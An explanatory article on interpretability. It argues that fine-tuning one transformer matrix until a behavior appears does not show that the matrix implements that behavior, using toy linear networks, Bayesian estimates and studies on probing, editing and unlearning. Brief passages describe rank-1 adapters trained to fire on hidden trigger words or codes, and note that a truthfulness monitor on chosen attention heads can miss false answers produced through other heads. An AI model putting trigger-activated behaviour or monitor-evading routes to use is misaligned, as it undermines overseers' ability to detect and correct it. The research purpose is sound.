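# Why successfully fine-tuning one transformer weight matrix does not show that the matrix implements the behavior

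## What does it mean to fine-tune one weight matrix, and what is inferred when it works?

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters, often billions of numbers, determine these probabilities, and training adjusts them. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on far fewer examples, to give it a new task, style or piece of knowledge.

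Researchers can fine-tune only a small part of the network, even a single weight matrix (one rectangular table of parameters), and leave all other parameters unchanged. The model often begins to show the behavior they trained it to show, and some then conclude that the behavior is located in that matrix. Whether this conclusion follows is a question for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, and the answer depends a good deal on what "located" means.

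What is inferred also depends on what counts as a behavior. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) defines a behavior by input-output pairs on a specific dataset. By this definition, the share of true answers on a fixed list of questions is a behavior, but truthfulness in general is not. The choice of dataset matters because an explanation that holds on one set of inputs may fail on another.

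### The parts of a transformer block

At each token position, a transformer maintains a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all layers so far. The model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, then adds its result back. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) uses Alpaca-7B as its test case, which has 32 blocks and a stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

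Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads (32 in each block of Alpaca-7B), and each head uses four matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K convert the stream at each position into a query vector and a key vector. The head compares a position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones to set how much it draws from each. The value matrix W_V computes the vectors that the head carries over, and the output matrix W_O maps their weighted average back into the stream. Elhage and colleagues emphasize that a head's attention pattern, meaning how much it draws from each position, is separable from what it transfers. Changing W_O therefore leaves the attention patterns of its own layer unchanged and alters only what the layer writes, although the patterns of later layers may shift.

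The MLP layer acts on every position separately. Its up projection maps the stream to a wider vector, typically four times as wide, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and the down projection maps the result back. Many recent models, Llama and Qwen among them, add a gate projection, whose output multiplies that of the up projection entry by entry:

MLP(x) = W_down [ σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ]

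Two other kinds of parameter are much smaller. A bias vector is a list of numbers that a layer adds to the output of a matrix multiplication, and it is the same for every input. A normalization layer rescales the stream before it enters an attention or MLP layer. The classic version subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. Elhage and colleagues leave both out of their equations. One can fold biases into the weight matrices by adding a dimension that always equals one, and merge normalization into neighboring matrices except for a variable scaling, so the division into named components is partly a matter of convention.

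### Full fine-tuning, freezing and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the pretrained parameters as Φ₀ and the fine-tuned parameters as Φ₀ + ΔΦ. Training changes the parameters in repeated small steps along the gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to make the target text more probable. A frozen parameter is left out of these steps but still takes part in every computation, and the gradient for a trainable matrix depends on all the frozen layers after it. Training one matrix therefore fits it to the rest of the network, which stays fixed.

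One-matrix fine-tuning freezes everything except a single matrix. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) implements one such method, FT-L, by training only the down projection of one layer. The experimenters tried six of a model's 32 layers at three learning rates and ran the best combination on three collections of text. On all three, it beat the untuned model but fell short of ordinary fine-tuning. The original motive for FT-L was the view that one can write a fact to a small, identifiable part of the network. Other researchers train the query, key and value matrices separately to compare them, and *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the value matrix often performs best in this line of work.

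Much of this work uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method that Hu and colleagues introduced. It keeps the original matrix W frozen and replaces it in the computation by

W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is far smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model is initially identical to the original. For an input x, the layer computes Wx + (α/r)BAx, where the constant α scales the update. After training, one can add the scaled product to W and store the result as a single matrix the same size as W. LoRA on one matrix is therefore a form of one-matrix fine-tuning in which the change to W has rank at most r.

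A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-r update to it trains 4,096r numbers in each of B and A. At rank 1 that is 8,192 numbers, or about 0.05% as many as the matrix has entries. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it is less than one parameter in 800,000. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice in GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288, although they adapted matrices throughout the network. When such a small update to one matrix works, it looks as if the experimenter has found the one small spot where the behavior resides.

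### Three claims about one trained matrix

Suppose a researcher takes a model that answers English questions in English, trains only the output matrix of block 12 on examples with French answers, and finds that the model then answers new English questions in French. People discussing such results often conflate at least three different claims.

The installation claim is that training this component can make the model show the behavior. The experiment establishes this directly, but the claim is about the component and the training method together. For example, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant-Layer ZO*, trained one whole layer of LLaMA2-7B at a time and froze the others. With ordinary gradients, most layers gave a clear improvement over the untuned model. With zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the gradient from how random perturbations of the parameters change the loss,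 only 4 of the 32 layers improved accuracy on COPA, a multiple-choice dataset. The pretrained layers were the same in both cases, so a failure to install a behavior may reflect the optimizer rather than the layer. The results with ordinary gradients also show that an installation claim can be true of many layers at once.

The difference claim is that the change to this component accounts for the difference between the original and the fine-tuned model. After one-matrix fine-tuning, this is true by construction. If the original model is f(W, R), where W is the chosen matrix and R is all the other parameters, then the fine-tuned model is f(W′, R). Putting W back into the fine-tuned model gives exactly the original, and putting W′ into the original gives exactly the fine-tuned model. This would be true for any matrix the researcher had picked, however the network produces French, so we learn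 nothing from doing the swap. The difference claim is an empirical question only when training has also changed R. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) study that situation in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* by swapping individual matrices of a fully fine-tuned model into the original.

Some statements about where knowledge is located amount to the difference claim. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) studies facts that editing methods had written into a single layer of GPT-2 XL, and it describes that layer as the place where the knowledge is located. Later fine-tuning of a window of layers damaged the edited facts most when the window was centered on layer 10, the edited layer. We would expect this if the later training partly overwrote the edit. The finding helps anyone who wants to preserve an edit, but it doesn't show how the model gets from a question to the edited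 answer.

The implementation claim is that this component performs the computation that produces the behavior. It can be made about either the original model or the fine-tuned one. For the original model, it means that the output matrix of block 12 already performed this computation whenever the model wrote French, for instance in reply to a French prompt. For the fine-tuned model, it means that the new matrix W′ performs it now. Either claim can be true without the other. The original model may have used quite different parts to write French, and training may have created a second way to produce the same output. In the fine-tuned model, W′ may do little more than add a signal to the residual stream, which triggers frozen layers that could already write French. If the original model never showed the behavior on any input, it may have had no mechanism that implemented it.

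The word "localization" is ambiguous between these. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use it to mean finding which parts of the network matter for a behavior, regardless of what those parts compute. Even strong evidence for localization in this sense would not show that those parts implement the behavior.

### The inference in use

Wang and Veitch describe an idealized template that they say fits many interpretability studies, and they cite 17 works as examples. Researchers first use a heuristic to pick a candidate location in the model. They run the model on a set of inputs and record its internal representations. Then they edit the representations at the candidate location and let the model generate new outputs. If the outputs change as one would expect if the target behavior had changed, they take this as evidence that the behavior is located there. For example, an edit that makes a model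 act as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome would count as evidence that the edited location encodes the concept of the Eiffel Tower.

The template concerns edits to activations, while fine-tuning edits weights. The difference is small. Wang and Veitch show that a rank-1 LoRA update to an output matrix is equivalent to an edit of what that layer adds to the residual stream. After comparing suspected locations with random ones, they conclude that a successful edit supports localization only in the tautological sense that an edit at this location can modify the behavior, which is the installation claim described above.

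*Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025) applies a version of the template to weights. It hypothesizes that the attention output matrices are the single or at least the most important module for reasoning. It explicitly assumes that if a model reasons well after fine-tuning only its attention output matrices and normalization parameters, then the attention output matrices are crucial to reasoning. To test the hypothesis, Shao and Wu trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked reasoning traces and varied which parameters could change. They also had to train the embeddings and the output head (the matrix that turns the final stream into token probabilities), because the runs did not converge otherwise.

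| Trained parameters | Billions trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.167 | 0.836 | 0.485 |
| Embeddings, output head, normalization | 1.5 | 0.200 | 0.756 | 0.444 |
| The same plus output matrices | 3.2 | 0.367 | 0.890 | 0.520 |
| The same plus query, key and value matrices | 5.6 | 0.300 | 0.886 | 0.525 |
| All | 32.8 | 0.367 | 0.906 | 0.591 |

These results support the installation claim reasonably well. Training the output matrices matched full fine-tuning on the AIME 2024 competition problems and came close on MATH-500, but not on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 0.167 to 0.367 means the model solved 11 problems instead of 5. The comparison doesn't include a run that trains the MLP matrices without the output matrices, or one that trains the query, key and value matrices without them, so we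 can't tell whether the output matrices are special or another set would have done as well. The trained set was also large, since it included the output matrices of all 64 blocks.

As further evidence, Shao and Wu also copied matrices from a reasoning model into a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Copying the output matrices raised the AIME score from 0.067 to 0.200, while copying the query, key and value matrices or the MLP matrices reduced it to zero. This result is relevant to the difference claim for a fully trained model, but the gain largely disappeared at 7 billion parameters and above. Shao and Wu present their conclusion as a hypothesis and acknowledge that they tested a narrow range of models and benchmarks.

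A similar experiment on smaller Qwen2.5 models points to a different component. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026), training only the MLP matrices came within one point, on average, of training the full set of modules. Training only the query, key and value matrices did far worse, with accuracy on ARC-Easy questions at 44.87% against 93.69% in the 3-billion-parameter model. The paper concludes that adaptation to the target tasks relies strongly on the MLP projections. The tasks differ from those of Shao and Wu, so the two results are compatible as claims about where training can install a behavior. It is harder to infer from them where abilities reside, because Shao and Wu did not train the MLP matrices alone, and the four module choices in the Null-Basis LoRA experiment did not include the output matrices alone.

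### Why the location matters

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, discusses knowledge editing, steering and monitoring as practical uses, and lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks. The harm from being wrong about where a behavior is implemented depends on the use. An engineer who wants an efficient way to give a model a new style needs only the installation claim. If training block 12 works, it doesn't matter that training block 20 would have worked too.

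Showing that one can monitor a model's truthfulness by examining a small set of attention heads requires much more. Wang and Veitch argue that one would have to show that this location is unique, or at least necessary. If the model can start producing false answers through other heads, a monitor on the chosen ones may detect nothing unusual.

Editing aims to change one thing and leave the rest alone. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that some forms of learning may require intervention only in the layers where the relevant abstraction resides, which would disrupt existing capabilities less and give better control over the scope of a change. The hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it takes more than a score on the target behavior. It also requires checking whether the behavior transfers to new contexts where it should apply and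 stays out of those where it should not. The study includes both checks.

The importance of this distinction is probably clearest when the goal is to remove information from a model. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal data of invented people, allowing each group of records to update only a preselected, random 5% of the eligible weights. The difference claim was therefore true by design, because it was known which weights the records had changed. *LACUNA* then applied existing unlearning methods, which are meant to make a model forget. These methods did well when judged by the models' outputs, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the data. A simple gradient method aimed at the correct weights erased the data far more robustly.

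Ordinary training leaves no such record of which weights hold which data. An attribution method's output cannot replace that record. Boglioni and colleagues reject treating such output as the truth because the test would be circular, measuring only agreement with that method. Training a single matrix until a model stops reciting a phone number shows that the matrix can suppress the number, but the weights that stored it may be unchanged.

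## Why does success not show that the matrix implements the behavior?

In the earlier example, a researcher trained the output matrix of block 12 until the model answered English questions in French. W is that matrix, and R is all the other parameters. Training found a new matrix W′ for which f(W′, R) answers in French, so at least one such matrix exists. An optimizer searched for W′, and any matrix that made the model answer in French would have counted as a success.

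When training can change every entry, W′ replaces the original matrix W, so whether a suitable W′ exists depends on R and the behavior, not on W. If W were filled with random numbers before training, the same matrices would be suitable. W does matter in practice because the optimizer starts from it, and it matters more under LoRA, where W′ can differ from W only by a low-rank update. But the experiment mostly tests R, while the claim that block 12 already produced the French in the original model is about W.

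If R allows a suitable change at most components, we should expect training to succeed wherever the researcher tries it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about studies that edit a suspected component and then check the output. Such a check doesn't show that the component is necessary for the change, that it is the best place to edit, or that an edit elsewhere would have failed.

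Success also does not show that W′ implements the behavior in the fine-tuned model, because the model would get the same score if W′ only triggered frozen layers that could already write French.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, describes two errors that apply here. The first is to measure one thing and make a claim about another. For example, a researcher might measure whether a matrix can be changed to yield French, then report the result as where the model produces French. The second is to overlook overdetermination, in which several mechanisms are each sufficient for the same behavior, so finding one does not rule out the others.

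*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) keeps its conclusion within these limits. Intervening on the first third of a small model's layers gained 39.4 points, compared with 44.2 points for the same intervention on all layers. The paper concludes that this shows where the intervention is effective, not where the unmodified model's failure originates.

### How much should a success change the estimate?

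Suppose that before training, the researcher gives a probability of 0.10 to the hypothesis that the matrix implements French writing in the original model. Suppose also that training succeeds with probability 0.95 if the hypothesis is true and 0.90 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a success is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.905 ≈ 0.105

The experiment has raised the estimate by half a percentage point. If training a matrix that does not implement the behavior succeeded with probability 0.10 instead of 0.90, the same success would give

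0.095 / (0.095 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.095 / 0.185 ≈ 0.51

The successful run and its score are identical in the two cases, but the ratio of the two success probabilities is about 1.06 in the first case and 9.5 in the second. Repeating the run helps little when the ratio is close to one. In the first case, five successes would raise the estimate from 0.10 to only about 0.13, even if they were fully independent. A failure would be somewhat more informative, since it would lower the estimate to about 0.05, but it might have been caused by the optimizer.

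These numbers are made up, and real ones are hard to find. A researcher who has trained only one matrix has no estimate of how often training succeeds at matrices that do not implement the behavior. Hase and colleagues give some idea of how high that rate can be. They used ROME, a method that overwrites a fact by making a rank-one change to the down projection of one layer, on the 28-layer model GPT-J. Their rewrite score measures how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieves. It averaged 99% at layer 6, the default choice, and above 96% at the other layers they tested, except the last. A rewrite score is not a success probability, so one can't put it directly into the formula, but these scores make 0.90 look like a reasonable guess for this kind of edit.

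### Three matrices that can each learn the same function

One can solve a very small network by hand. It multiplies an input (x₁, x₂) by three matrices in turn and has no nonlinearity, so its output is W₃W₂W₁x. Writing each matrix row by row, let

W₁ = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], W₂ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], W₃ = [[1, 0], [0, 3]]

This network returns (2x₁, 3x₂). The behavior to install is swapping the two inputs, which is multiplication by S = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. No matrix in the original network moves anything from one coordinate to the other, so none of them implements the swap. To install it, one trains a single matrix until the whole product equals S:

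- Only W₁: W₁′ = W₂⁻¹W₃⁻¹S = [[0, 1], [1/3, 0]]
- Only W₂: W₂′ = W₃⁻¹SW₁⁻¹ = [[0, 1], [1/6, 0]]
- Only W₃: W₃′ = SW₁⁻¹W₂⁻¹ = [[0, 1], [1/2, 0]]

If the other two matrices are frozen and the training examples are varied enough, the squared error has a single minimum, so gradient descent with small enough steps would find each of these. The formula for W₁′ does not contain W₁, which is consistent with the argument above. For the input (6, 5), the values inside the network are as follows.

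| Trained matrix | After W₁ | After W₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (12, 5) | (12, 5) | (12, 15) |
| W₁ | (5, 2) | (5, 2) | (5, 6) |
| W₂ | (12, 5) | (5, 2) | (5, 6) |
| W₃ | (12, 5) | (12, 5) | (5, 6) |

The three trained networks compute the same function, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them. A researcher who trained W₂ first would see the correct output for every input, but would be wrong to infer that W₂ had been the swapping matrix all along.

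This interchangeability is a general property of linear networks. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ can change what each layer computes, but it leaves the product W₂W₁, and so the network's function, unchanged. In the example, Q = [[0, 6], [1, 0]] turns the network with the trained W₁ into the network with the trained W₂. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) starts from this known fact and shows that the intermediate values of a two-layer linear network can take almost any form while the output on the training data stays optimal. One demonstration uses weights that make the hidden representations form the shape of an elephant.

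They also find that networks that have to withstand noise in their own parameters lose much of this freedom and must use task-specific representations. This may make some arrangements more likely than others in normally trained networks, but it does not stop a researcher from installing a function in an unlikely place.

Suppose W₁ had been [[1, 0], [0, 0]], with the other two matrices as before. The first step then discards the second input, so (6, 5) and (6, 7) both become (6, 0), and no choice of W₂ or W₃ can give them different outputs. Only a change to W₁ can install the swap, and the solution is again [[0, 1], [1/3, 0]]. A researcher who trained each matrix in turn would see one success and two failures. This pattern shows that W₁ has access, meaning that it receives the information the behavior needs and can influence the output, while the later matrices never receive that information.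 It does not show that the swap belongs to W₁, although it may look like strong evidence for that, because the original W₁ discarded the second input. A matrix can also lack access because it cannot influence the output as needed. If W₃ were [[1, 0], [0, 0]], the second output would always be zero, and only a change to W₃ could fix it.

Comparing components is therefore better than testing one, but a component can also do best in the comparison because it has better access. Only experiments can show how often this happens in transformers. The small network shows only that components can be interchangeable, because transformers are nonlinear and one can't usually invert their frozen parts.

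It also does not affect the claim about the fine-tuned model, because the trained matrix does perform the swap there. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) provides a case where the trained part cannot be implementing the behavior. Zhong and Andreas took two-layer transformers with random weights and trained only the input embeddings, only the output matrix, or both. In one task, the model reads up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then one of the markers again, and has to return the matching value. Training only the input embeddings gave 100% accuracy, while training only the output matrix gave 17.7%.

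The input embeddings cannot search for the matching marker. They are lookup tables that assign a vector to each token and each position regardless of the rest of the sequence, so they cannot compare one marker with another. The frozen random attention layers must do the searching, and training the embeddings encoded the tokens in a way those layers could use. Inferring the search's location from the success of training would wrongly place it in the embeddings. The output matrix had worse access to the frozen layers' computation because it can only read what they leave at the final position.

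### The same problem in probing

A similar problem arose earlier in probing, where researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the internal vectors of a frozen model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that accurate prediction does not by itself show that the model represents parts of speech, because the probe may have learned the task itself. If the vectors preserve the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any labeling of it, including one that the model never uses.

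To measure this, they devised control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real task, and kept it fixed across all occurrences of the word. "Dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On vectors from ELMo, a language model of 2018, Hewitt and Liang obtained these results for parts of speech:

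| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the large neural network learned random tags nearly as well as real ones, so it would probably have scored well whether or not ELMo organized words by part of speech. By the reasoning in the Bayesian example, its 97.3% accuracy is therefore poor evidence about ELMo.

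In the same study, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses this. Here too, a location may score higher because it is easier to use.

A researcher could apply the same idea to fine-tuning by training the output matrix of block 12 on an arbitrary rule, such as replying in a language randomly assigned to the question's first word. If the matrix learned this rule as readily as it learned to reply in French, the success with French would mainly reflect how much a change to the matrix can express. The analogy is imperfect because a trained matrix, unlike a probe, sits inside the model, where the frozen layers after it can do further work. Even for probes, *Probing via Prompting*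 (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. In that study, a probe built from prompts reached 74.48% on a random-tag task, although other evidence suggested that it was highly selective. Attributing success to the trained part alone seems even less safe when that part is a matrix inside the model.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, which avoids having to tune the probe as selectivity requires. Control tasks are still used. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with controls designed to catch probes that only detect how far along a chain of reasoning a state is.

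The problem with probing can persist even when one intervenes on the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* for a method that tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The method trains a map from the network's internal state to the algorithm's variables, swaps the values of those variables between runs on different inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With sufficiently flexible maps, randomly initialized language models passed this test with 100% accuracy on a task of working out which person in a sentence receives something. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the problem, but requires assuming that the network encodes information linearly.

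### The objection from small edits

The argument so far has relied on the trained part being flexible, but a defender of localization can reply that many successful edits are tiny. Wang and Veitch consider this reply. They grant that editing half of a model's attention heads could probably produce any behavior, but an extremely constrained edit seems different. At two bytes per number, a rank-1 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 16 kilobytes. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that updates of less than one kilobyte often came close to full fine-tuning, though only with reinforcement learning on large models. The defender concludes that a mechanism for writing French or doing mathematics could not fit into so little space, so it must already have been in the model and the edit must have located it.

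In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. They measure the information a model contains about the task by how much shorter that program can be when it has access to the model's weights. They found that programs of about 151 kilobytes could adapt models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to perform well on some of their tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. Most of the information needed for those tasks was evidently already in the weights. But the program has access to all the weights at once, so this measure doesn't show which matrix contains the information.

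The second half does not follow, because a small edit can redirect machinery that lies elsewhere. Take a network that computes

y = x + s(Sx − x)

where S is the swap matrix from before and s is a single number, initially zero. The network returns its input unchanged. Setting s to 1 makes it swap. This edit could hardly be smaller, and it succeeds perfectly, but s does no swapping. The matrix S does, and nobody trained it.

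Low rank does not identify a location either, at least in the linear case. If F = W₃W₂W₁ is the function of the original network, the change that the middle matrix needs is

W₂′ − W₂ = W₃⁻¹(S − F)W₁⁻¹

Multiplying by invertible matrices leaves the rank unchanged, so this change has the same rank as S − F, as do the changes required in W₁ and W₃. In the example above, all three changes have rank two. If the network had originally returned its inputs unchanged, S − F would have been [[−1, 1], [1, −1]], which has rank one, and a rank-1 update to any of the three matrices would have installed the swap. The rank therefore depends on how the new function differs from the old one and is the same whichever matrix is trained.

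Full-sized models give good evidence that small edits tend to work by redirection. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained one vector per layer and added it to the model's internal state at every position, for every input. Across 18 language models and 17 tasks, mean accuracy was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the unmodified models. Since the added vectors are the same for every question, the frozen model must compute every difference between its answers to different questions. Because the experiment changed every layer, it is evidence about how little an edit has to contain but not about where the edit has to be.

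Redirection explains less when the behavior is arbitrary, because no frozen layer can already contain a cipher invented after the model was trained. Gröger and colleagues tested a letter cipher and a lookup table, and report that in these cases the adaptation supplies the table while the base model supplies the ability to use one. Zhong and Andreas found a related limit when the task was to memorize a random mapping between integers. Training only the embeddings and the output matrix stored about 5% of the examples, compared with about 80% for a fully trained transformer. For behaviors like these, the trained component may well hold something essential, but it does so because the researcher trained that component. The result does not show where the original model would have stored such a table.

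The defender could repair the argument by adding the premise that the same small edit fails at other places with equally good access. That would lower the 0.90 in the Bayesian example toward 0.10. But that premise has to be tested separately, and when Wang and Veitch trained edits for truthfulness at randomly chosen single heads, several worked equally well.

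## How can one matrix change what the rest of a transformer does?

Training one matrix changes the inputs to the frozen layers after it, and the output changes only through those layers. The effect depends on what the matrix multiplies, where its result goes and how the later layers respond. Fairly simple algebra describes these effects and shows that some components are exact substitutes for each other, and that training others cannot produce certain behaviors at all.

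### What a rank-1 update reads and writes

At rank 1, the product BA in LoRA is a column vector b times a row vector a. Leaving out the constant scale, the layer computes

Wx + b(a·x)

The dot product a·x is a single number that measures how strongly the input matches a, and the update adds b in proportion to it. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) treats this number as the adapter's activation, which one can record for every token. If W is an attention output matrix, x is the combined output of the heads, and the update adds a multiple of b directly to the residual stream. This resembles adding a steering vector, a fixed vector that researchers use to shift the model's behavior. Wang and Veitch note that an ordinary steering vector is added with constant strength, while a·x changes with the input.

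The update's effect depends on how much a·x varies between tokens. Suppose each input has two coordinates, and the first is 10 for every token.

| Token | Input x | a·x for a = (0.1, 0) | a·x for a = (0.05, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| visited | (10, −1.2) | 1 | −0.1 |
| the | (10, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Norway | (10, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| quickly | (10, −0.8) | 1 | 0.1 |

With a = (0.1, 0), the layer adds b at every token, exactly as a steering vector would. With a = (0.05, 0.5), it adds b at "Norway" and almost nothing elsewhere, so the update acts as a conditional switch. In general, if x̄ is the average input, then

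b(a·x) = b(a·x̄) + b(a·(x − x̄))

Every rank-1 update is therefore a fixed vector plus a part that varies with the token. The fixed part can be large in real models because their activations share a large common component. For this reason, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) subtract the average activation before comparing activations in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. If every training example calls for a French answer, the fixed part may be enough to produce one, and nothing in the data favors learning a condition for when to answer in French.

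The same study shows that rank-1 updates can also be quite selective. The researchers trained 48 rank-1 adapters to make a model produce a short list of words after a trigger, using training data that also included ordinary sentences and near-miss triggers. Adapters with a thematic trigger, such as the word "Norway", fired on 97.7% of new prompts with the trigger and on 2.0% of control sentences. Adapters with a three-digit code as the trigger fired on 95.3% of new trigger prompts, 0.1% of other codes and 4.5% of near-miss codes. A single vector a could separate these cases only because the frozen layers before the adapter already gave them different representations.

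The update is only loosely a "switch", because it has no threshold. In the example above, a token with the input (10, −3) would give a·x = −1, and the layer would subtract b. Any sharp cutoff has to come from the nonlinear layers that follow.

An adapter of rank r computes r such numbers. As *SOS-LoRA* (2026) points out, two inputs that give the same numbers receive the same change, however different the inputs are. At rank 1, the adapter can only add different amounts of one vector. It could in principle represent 26 letters as 26 different amounts, but the frozen layers would then have to turn those amounts into letters.

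For other matrices, b does not go straight into the stream. A rank-1 update to the up projection of a gated MLP changes the MLP's output by

(a·x) W_down [ σ(W_gate x) ⊙ b ]

The gate values depend on x, so both the size and the direction of the change depend on the token. De Schamphelaere and colleagues simplify this by leaving out the gate and using W_down b as the direction that their adapters write.

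### Components that can replace each other exactly

A value bias b_V adds the same vector to every value vector in a head. Since the attention weights p_j sum to one, the weighted average becomes

Σ p_j (v_j + b_V) = Σ p_j v_j + b_V

The value bias b_V passes through unchanged wherever the head attends, as Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) show in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*. The output matrix then turns b_V into W_O b_V, so it has exactly the same effect as an output bias of W_O b_V. For example, if W_O = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], the value bias (3, 1) and the output bias (5, 1) are the same change. With several heads, the contributions add up. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, observes that training can determine only their total, not how it divides among the separate biases.

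An output bias cannot always be replaced by a value bias. In Alpaca-7B, one head has 128 value dimensions and the residual stream has 4,096, so a value bias in one head can produce only some of the possible output biases. Value biases across all the heads of a layer can produce any output bias if the heads' combined output matrix is invertible.

The gain of a normalization layer is also interchangeable with weights elsewhere. If x̂ is the normalized stream and g the gain, the next matrix computes

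W(g ⊙ x̂) = (W diag(g)) x̂

For W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], g = (2, 0.5) and x̂ = (1, 1), W(g ⊙ x̂) = W(2, 0.5) = (3, 8). Merging the gains g into the matrix first gives W diag(g) = [[2, 1], [6, 2]], and multiplying this by x̂ also gives (3, 8). *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this equality to compress models. It merges the gains into the matrices that follow and the mean subtraction into the output matrices that come before, without changing the model's function. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describe the same merging of gains for RMSNorm, a simpler normalization that rescales without subtracting the mean. A learned shift β similarly becomes a bias Wβ.

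Training the gain before an attention layer is equivalent to rescaling the columns of every head's query, key and value matrices, using the same factors for each matrix. Few changes to a single matrix have this form, so changing the gain generally can't reproduce the effect of training W_Q alone.

Some changes to a head's query matrix can be made in its key matrix instead, and vice versa. Without biases or a position encoding inside the attention layer, the head's scores depend on these matrices only through the product W_K^T W_Q. Replacing W_Q with (I + S)W_Q therefore has the same effect as replacing W_K with (I + S)^T W_K, because both give W_K^T (I + S) W_Q. If training changes W_Q only by recombining its existing outputs, a change to W_K could have had the same effect. The result would then be no better evidence that the query matrix holds the new behavior than that the key matrix does.

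Morrow calculates how much freedom there is to change both the query and key matrices without changing any attention score. For a head with D dimensions, these changes form a D²-dimensional family, or 16,384 dimensions when D is 128. The value and output matrices have the same freedom, but rotary position encoding (RoPE) reduces it to D dimensions for queries and keys. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions, so the matrix S must commute with every rotation.

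The effect of adding a vector to the residual stream can depend on where it is added. A bias on the attention output of block 12 changes the input to that block's MLP, while the same bias on the MLP's down projection is added too late to do so. The two biases therefore have different effects whenever adding the vector to the MLP's input changes its output.

### Why a key bias usually does nothing

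A key bias b_K adds the same vector to every key. The score for position j then becomes

q·(k_j + b_K) = q·k_j + q·b_K

The added term does not depend on j. The softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights, exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so a constant added to every score cancels. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5.

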